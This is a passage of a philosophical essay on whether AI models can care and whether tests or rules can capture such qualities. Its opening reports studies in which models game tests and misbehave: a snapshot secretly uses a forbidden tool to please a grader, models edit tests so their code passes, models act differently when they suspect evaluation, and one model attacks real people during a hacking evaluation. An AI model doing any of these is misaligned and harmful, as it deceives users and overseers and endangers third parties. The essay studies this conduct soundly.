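The late snapshot's behaviour closely matches the grader's row. Its odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, while the early snapshot's odds only doubled. Someone who saw only the 9% might have concluded that the late snapshot took promises seriously. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and used the forbidden tool without telling the user. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model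 could succeed only by falsifying a report.

These snapshots had not received safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. They come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on thousands of documents may also change a model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one particular party. It correctly identified the models that served the grader and the leadership, but the one that served users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the result makes small gaps hard to interpret.

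Two models from another organisation, Redwood Research, were a better check because they had already learned in training to cheat by editing the tests for their code. On short tasks, one model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

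The method is better at showing that a model doesn't care than that it does. A model that kept its promise in both columns would pass, but it might be following an authority the researchers hadn't included, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models. The test also can't distinguish a model that wants high scores for their own sake from one that wants them as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

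### Machines that suspect a test

A behavioural test of whether a machine cares is weaker evidence if the machine suspects it is being tested, because its good behaviour may then show only how it acts in front of an examiner. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its safety tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, together with readings of the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the review linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

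A machine can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

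This looks like strong evidence of understanding without caring, but the model may not have considered the harm until someone asked. A reminder likewise helped LLMs with the story of Mark and his dog. But the two explanations partly overlap. A person who cares about not hurting others usually doesn't need a reminder to consider whether they might be about to, and someone who always finds a bad reason to think the victims aren't real probably doesn't care very much.

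### Moral Turing tests

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a *moral Turing test*, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine about morality and tries to tell them apart. They noticed that the interrogator might recognise the machine because it behaves better than people do. So they also suggested a comparative version, in which the interrogator reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did and says which acted less morally. The machine passes if the interrogator doesn't pick the machine more often than the person.

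They also recognised that the conversational version favours machines that are good at giving reasons. A Kantian might accept this, since Kantians care about the reasoning behind an act, but people credit young children with kindness long before the children can explain it. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen still thought that machines capable of following moral principles, let alone understanding them, were a long way off.

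In a trial published in 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 299 American adults to rate moral judgements written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them who had written each one. Participants rated GPT-4's judgements above people's on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written some of the judgements, participants identified which ones more often than chance. GPT-4 therefore did well on the comparative version of the test but failed the original version, possibly because participants recognised its answers by their higher quality.

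In *The Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defends a test of this type as a sufficient sign that a machine acts morally. *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI* (Antipov, 2025) lists problems that critics raise, including imitation and the absence of understanding. Bohn's defence is weakest in the case of the shopkeeper, whose prices would pass the comparative test whatever his motive. If he could also talk well about fairness, he would pass the original test too.

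In 2025 Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues released MoReBench, a benchmark that assesses the reasoning models give for moral decisions. It contains 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts about what good reasoning should include or avoid. A model can lose marks for overlooking a person whom a decision would hurt, even if it recommends the right decision. This makes the benchmark harder to pass by luck than a test that scores only verdicts. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the verdict, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when it had added the numbers another way.

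Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Nature* in 2026 that researchers should test whether a model gives morally appropriate answers because of morally relevant considerations. One of their cases concerns a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. A sensible adviser might ask how the family will feel about a man who is both the child's biological father and its grandfather. An objection about incest would suggest that the model was reacting to a superficial resemblance, since no relatives have sex. Such cases work much like the tourist example, but they test whether a model is reasoning morally or only associating words. They don't show whether it cares, because someone can reason well about ethics and still behave badly.

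### The same words under another name

People who receive sympathy from a machine often feel that something is missing. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak published experiments in which people described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or an AI system. The researchers varied who recipients were told had written the reply independently of who had actually written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from an AI.

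Matan Rubin and colleagues reported the same effect of the label in 2025. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to people. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive. Those who suspected that AI had helped to write a reply labelled as human found it less supportive. The label's effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

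Readers in these experiments inferred the lack of care from what they already believed about machines. They could not have detected it in the text, because the wording was the same under both labels. When Yin and colleagues compared AI replies with human ones, the AI replies did better.

That doesn't make their reaction irrational. A widow may reasonably value condolence letters from her late husband's colleagues less if she learns that a secretary signed them all, even though the words are the same. "I'm so sorry, I know how much this hurts" is partly a claim about the sender, so whether it is true depends partly on who sent it. This fits the finding that the label mattered most for replies that claimed to share a feeling. The experiments show that people assume machines don't care, but not whether that assumption is correct.

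Not everyone reacts this way. In another 2025 study, Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked outsiders to rate replies to other people's troubles. The outsiders found AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and preferred the AI replies even when they knew who had written each one. One likely reason is that the outsiders were judging writing, while the people in the other experiments hoped that somebody cared about them.

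### What caring might consist in

Whether behaviour can settle the question depends on what caring is. On one view, to care about something is to act for its sake consistently, across many situations and even when that means giving up other things. Behaviour is then the right evidence, and experiments like the one with the broken promises are early attempts to collect it. One odd consequence of this view is that a company that protects its own survival through every change of staff would count as caring about its survival, though many people would say that only its employees care about anything. Defenders of the view can accept this, or they can require more flexibility than companies show.

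Other philosophers require a body, or at least something to lose. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus suggested in *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior* that detached, logical intelligence may depend on more basic forms that involve the whole organism. He pointed out that computers handled logic very well but struggled with abilities that people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. Machines without living bodies now recognise patterns very well, so that part of his evidence no longer holds.

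The idea that caring needs a stake has lasted better. An LLM's developers can copy it, stop it and start it again from the same file, so it is hard to say what would count as a loss for it. Epoché Magazine (2023) argues that computers might come to give a damn if their designers made them more responsive to limits such as finite time. A robot that had to find its own electricity and couldn't be restored would have more at stake than a chatbot. But it might show concern only for its battery, whereas people also care about things that can't affect them, such as what happens to strangers after their own death. Having a stake may therefore explain how caring begins but not be part of what caring is.

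The most demanding view is that caring requires feeling, so a machine without experiences can't care, however it acts. On this view, behaviour matters only as evidence of feeling, and an LLM's behaviour is especially poor evidence because LLMs learned to write from people who described their feelings. The view matches what many people want from a friend, but it fits less well with how they judge a nurse who, after thirty years, feels very little on most shifts but still gets up at night to turn a patient nobody else would have checked on. Most people would say that she cares about her patients, but would hesitate to say the same of a visitor who cries at the bedside and never returns.

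## Whether formal criteria can capture human qualities

Most people can tell when a nurse cares about her patients, but few could write down a rule that picks out everyone who cares. Philosophers call a quality *codifiable* if people can state it in full as rules that take no further judgement to apply. People often conclude that because kindness or good sense isn't codifiable, no machine can have it, or no test can detect it. These are three separate claims, and each can be true of a quality when the other two are false.

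Whether rules can define a human quality, whether a machine can have it, and whether a test can detect it are separate questions. Rules can define marital fidelity, since a spouse is faithful if they have slept with nobody else since the wedding. But a machine can't marry, and no examiner can reliably tell who has been faithful. Nobody has written down rules for what tickles, and a chatbot has no skin, but tickling someone quickly shows whether they are ticklish. If caring about a promise means acting for its sake across many situations, a machine might do so, even though nobody could list in advance what that requires and every test left room for another motive. People can't say how they recognise a familiar face, but phones can do it too, and the ability is easy to test.

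### Knowing more than one can tell

Faces were a favourite example of the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that a description of someone we know usually fits millions of other people, though we could pick out our acquaintance from all of them at a glance. The British police had a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which witnesses assembled a likeness, and even then the picture was only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when shown photographs of his suspected accomplice, Harry Gold, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking about.

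Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on its features without attending to them. Pianists rely on their fingers in the same way, and may be unable to keep playing if they concentrate on them. Knowledge is *tacit* to the extent that people can't tell what they are relying on. In an experiment Polanyi cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon anticipated the shocks, but couldn't correctly identify the syllables that came before them.

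Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they can't fully put into words, because the pupil has to discover whatever the instructions leave out. A medical student who has memorised the symptoms of a disease still has to learn to recognise it in patients. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) concluded that wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable, because someone must always understand the words and apply them. Carroll's Tortoise raises the same problem when he accepts every rule of inference Achilles states but still doesn't draw the conclusion.

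But a skill can be tacit and still have a rule. Polanyi gives one for cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip over has to steer into a curve with a radius r that depends on their speed v and their angle of imbalance a:

r ∝ v² / a

A cyclist travelling twice as fast must correct the same imbalance by steering along a curve with four times the radius. Hardly any cyclists know this, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright, but an engineer could program a robot to use it. Polanyi accepted that researchers might find out how people keep their balance, but his point was that people could cycle before anyone had. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses "tacit knowledge" for rules that a system represents implicitly and that affect its behaviour. A researcher might be able to write down what a model knows tacitly in this sense, even if the model couldn't.

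Polanyi thought that people would be right to deny thought and feeling to a machine, however well it reproduced human behaviour. He held that we know another person's mind only by entering into their bodily actions, as a novice follows a master's movements. Even if people do recognise minds this way, failing to recognise one in a machine wouldn't show that the machine has none.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

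Turing (1950) considered the argument that people aren't machines because no set of rules covers everything they might have to do. Drivers have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but it doesn't cover a faulty light that shows both. They might decide that stopping is safest, but that could cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality.

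The next step in the argument is that people would be no better than machines if they had a definite set of rules for living, but they have no such rules, so they are not machines. This is a fallacy. Rain makes the street wet, but the lack of rain doesn't prove that the street is dry, because someone may have just washed it.

Turing suspected that the argument confuses *rules of conduct* with *laws of behaviour*. Rules of conduct are precepts a person can be aware of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A driver who faces the faulty light has no rule of conduct to follow, but laws of behaviour still apply to the driver's nerves and muscles.

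Turing accepted that anything governed by complete laws of behaviour is a machine of some sort. But failing to find such laws doesn't prove that there are none. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number they hadn't tried. The program followed exact laws that an observer would probably never discover.

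An LLM obeys laws of behaviour without having a full set of rules of conduct. Exact arithmetic determines the probability of each next word, but no programmer had to write down what the model should say about a traffic light that shows red and green together.

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of a 1972 book, Dreyfus (1992) objects that Turing's distinction supports AI less than it seems to. Aeroplanes and boats also obey the laws of physics, and nobody infers that they are computers. A computer could use physics to reproduce a person's behaviour only by calculating the motions of the person's body, which nobody in AI was trying to do. Researchers also assumed that rules at another level connect facts about the world with sensible responses, and Turing had given them no reason to believe that such rules exist.

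This was a good objection to the AI programs of the time. But neither Turing nor Dreyfus described anything quite like an LLM, which doesn't use arithmetic to simulate a body and doesn't work from a list of explicitly stated facts and rules.

### Dreyfus against the record

Dreyfus had two main reasons for thinking that rules couldn't produce intelligence. One was that people stop relying on rules as they become skilled. A beginner at chess follows rules, such as those about the value of the pieces. A more experienced player notices that the king's side is weak, and a grandmaster sees almost at once what is at stake and which move to make. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum held that people who tie their shoelaces are still unconsciously following the rule they first learned. Dreyfus answered that by the same logic, every cyclist is still using invisible training wheels.

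The other reason was relevance. Dreyfus imagines a baseball manager with a computer full of statistics. The manager replaces one batter with another, who hits a home run and wins the game. The team's owner complains that the second batter had the lower average. The manager replies that the second batter had the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner points out that he also had the lower average against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. More statistics would only prolong the argument. Knowing which facts are relevant requires knowing what kind of situation it is, which in turn requires knowing which facts are relevant. Dreyfus thought that people escape this circle through experience and through having human bodies, needs and feelings.

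The history of hand-written rules supports him. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but by 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Japan's government spent ten years on a project to build intelligent machines and closed it in 1992, conceding that it had made little difference to the computer market. After many years, researchers in New York gave up on a program for diagnosing blood diseases. They concluded that experienced doctors recognise patterns but can't explain how, much as Polanyi had said.

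By then Dreyfus had welcomed neural networks as an alternative, because they learn from examples without anyone having to state the rules. But he doubted that they would generalise as people do. He told a much-repeated story, which may not be true, about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of forests with tanks in them. It failed on new photographs because the original photographs with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus argued that a network would have to share enough human concerns and human structure to generalise appropriately. He said the approach was probably just getting "its deserved chance to fail", and he expected little progress in the foreseeable future.

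Neural networks without bodies or needs have since learned much of what he had in mind. One of his examples is the phrase "the idea is in the pen", which makes sense in a conversation about promising authors. A machine with rules about what fits into pig pens, playpens and fountain pens couldn't interpret it, but a current LLM can explain it easily.

Dreyfus was right that programmers couldn't give a computer common sense by writing out facts and rules, and that a skill need not rest on rules anyone can state. He was wrong, or at least far too pessimistic, about what a machine would need to learn such a skill. Neural networks run on ordinary digital computers that execute explicit instructions, so the obstacle was telling the computer what people know. Machines can still fail to recognize which facts are relevant. When GPT-6 Astra misread the runs it had cut short in its own experiment, it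 had the necessary facts but overlooked the relevant one.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and concludes from the same history that the valuable part of an LLM is exactly the part that rules can't capture. If people could describe everything an LLM does in readable rules, those rules would amount to an *expert system*, a program that applies rules collected from specialists. Cheng argues that no such description exists, because expert systems are weaker than LLMs.

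The argument's weak step is the one about expert systems. The expert systems people managed to write were weaker, but rules extracted from a trained network would be different from the rules in those systems. Researchers have already worked out how one small network adds on a 113-hour clock, and explaining the network did not make it any worse at adding.

Cheng also discusses Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade, and each of these depends on the others. Cheng holds that this makes the skill impossible to write down, even in principle. Mutual dependence does rule out a list of separate if-then rules, which is what expert systems used, but it doesn't rule out every kind of description. The cycling formula, for example, relates speed, imbalance and curve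 in a single line. A full account of an LLM may still be too long for any reader to follow.

### What a kind person sees

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell gives the best-known argument that moral understanding can't be codified. He begins with a kind person, who can be relied on to notice when a situation calls for kindness. This person acts kindly only because the situation calls for it. Someone who also needed the reward of a good reputation wouldn't be showing kindness. McDowell concludes that a virtue is a kind of sensitivity, and that this sensitivity is a form of knowledge.

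McDowell follows Aristotle in thinking that a virtuous person's knowledge can't be stated as a general principle that, together with the facts of a case, would prove which action is right. He thinks the same is true of any reasonably adult moral outlook. However carefully someone wrote a code, cases would arise in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong to that same person. They needn't have changed their mind, because the code never fully captured what they thought.

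McDowell's example is someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for the friend explains the action, but several concerns may bear on the same evening. The host may be relying on this guest, or the friend may have asked to be left alone. A virtuous person sees one of these facts as the one that matters here. When that fact is the friend's distress, McDowell thinks the party stops counting as a reason at all, rather than being outweighed. He also thinks no ranking of concerns laid down in advance would select the right one every time.

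A critic may say that without a principle, this person's judgements have nothing to be consistent with and are only reactions. McDowell answers with Wittgenstein's pupil, who is taught to "add 2" but writes 1004 after 1000. The example shows that having a rule doesn't guarantee the next step. People continue in the same way because they share a sense of what counts as similar. If arithmetic depends on that shared sense, it is unfair to hold the same dependence against ethics. Someone who runs out of arguments and says "Don't you see?" may be right even though they can't prove it.

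This answer removes an objection to McDowell's view but doesn't establish the view. Wittgenstein's example shows that a formula isn't enough by itself, but there is a formula for adding 2, and there could be one for kindness. McDowell's claim that there isn't one rests mainly on how implausible a complete code looks. Many readers will agree that it looks implausible. Some philosophers instead propose rules that always hold but can be outweighed by other rules, such as the rule that breaking a promise always counts against an action. People could write down all such rules, but someone would still have to judge how much each one weighs in a given case.

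McDowell's argument is about people, and it counts against only one way of building a machine, which is to give it a list of moral rules to apply. If he is right, such a machine would sooner or later do something its programmers found wrong. But the pupils he describes learn virtue from a few examples and an "and so on", and a neural network also learns from examples. He adds that this method works for people because they share a human nature and a way of life, and it is unclear how much of that background a machine can learn from what people write.

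The argument also applies to fixed marking schemes, which are themselves codes. If McDowell is right, even the detailed criteria in MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning, will sometimes penalise a good answer. They may still be right in most cases, which is as much as Aristotle expected of any generalisation about how to behave.

### Turning a quality into a score

People can often measure qualities they can't define. One example is cultural competence, which is roughly the ability to get along as a member of a culture. Nobody has a complete list of what it involves, but Segersven and Henttonen quantified it with their Finnish version of the Turing test.

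They did this in several steps, and each one left something out. First they replaced getting along in Finland with exchanging typed messages, which leaves out knowing how to behave at a funeral or when to say nothing. Then they replaced the quality of the messages with a judge's verdict on which witness was human, so the same answers would score differently with sharper judges. Finally, they counted the verdicts. Of the 178 that judges gave after individual questions, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided, for a score of (66 − 70)/178, or about −0.02, which is almost exactly chance.

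A score like this can conceal the judges' reasons, as one exchange shows. A judge asked what tips each witness would give their ten-year-old self. One said not to worry so much about what other people think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge based the verdict on style, citing a missing comma and a colloquial word like "gonna". The verdict counted towards the score as a judgement of who was human, though it had little to do with what either witness said about growing up.

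Half the judges began with cues of this kind, which misled them more often than not. Memories, feelings and tastes were more reliable cues, but judges who looked for them at some point were less confident in their final verdicts, so confidence was a poor guide to which evidence to trust.

How to interpret the score depends on one's view of measurement. The American physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it, a view known as *operationalism*. A few years earlier, the psychologist Edwin Boring had described intelligence as what the tests test. An operationalist would say that the model's cultural competence is its score, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the model also has the quality itself.

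Operationalism suits some qualities. A chess grandmaster is simply someone who has met the chess federation's criteria for the title. But operationalism makes it impossible to say that a test is bad. Suppose Segersven and Henttonen repeated their experiment with judges who had learned to ignore slang, and the model did much worse. Most people would say that the second experiment measured the same quality better, but an operationalist would have to say that it measured a different quality.

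Alcohol and mercury thermometers that agree at two points disagree slightly in between. Physicists treated both as fallible signs of one temperature, rather than as measures of two kinds, and looked for a better instrument. Researchers who check a test's construct validity do the same for human qualities, by comparing the test's results with other signs of the quality. This is harder with a machine, which lacks, for example, the usual other signs of cultural competence, such as having grown up in the country or having friends there.

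Segersven and Henttonen avoid much of the difficulty by claiming only that the test shows whether a machine can pass as a member of a group, which is close to what the judges observed. Someone who wants to know whether the model would be good company for people in that group needs other evidence.

### Experts and old friends

If every formal criterion leaves something out, it may seem better to ask someone who can recognize the quality. Polanyi describes specialists who need many years of practice before they can classify new insect specimens. Similarly, an experienced teacher may notice that a pupil has understood a poem even though the pupil's essay earns few marks under the official scheme.

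Experts have a mixed record, however. In 1954 Paul Meehl, who helped to develop the idea of construct validity, compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he reviewed, the formulas did at least as well. Unlike a formula, people tend to weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next. Even Segersven and Henttonen at first agreed on only 61% of the judges' reasons when sorting them into five categories they had drawn up themselves.

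The Finnish judges were experts of a kind, since they had spent their lives in the culture they were judging, but their sense of colloquial Finnish misled them when they judged a machine. This expertise depends on new cases resembling old ones. It is more reliable when experts soon learn of their mistakes, as a doctor may when test results come back, but hardly anyone gets that kind of feedback after judging whether a colleague is wise.

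Long acquaintance has an advantage over any examination, because a friend sees how someone behaves in situations that nobody designed as a test. Yet the physicists who worked beside Klaus Fuchs for years didn't suspect that he was passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. McDowell himself warns that selfish fantasy distorts moral vision, and this can affect how people judge their friends, since few want to discover that they have chosen them badly.

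Getting to know a machine is difficult in its own way, because a company may replace a model that someone has talked to every day for months with a version that behaves differently. But millions of people can talk to the same model and quickly compare transcripts, so inconsistent behavior can be easier to discover in a model than in a person, who can be charming to friends and cruel at home for years if the two groups never talk.
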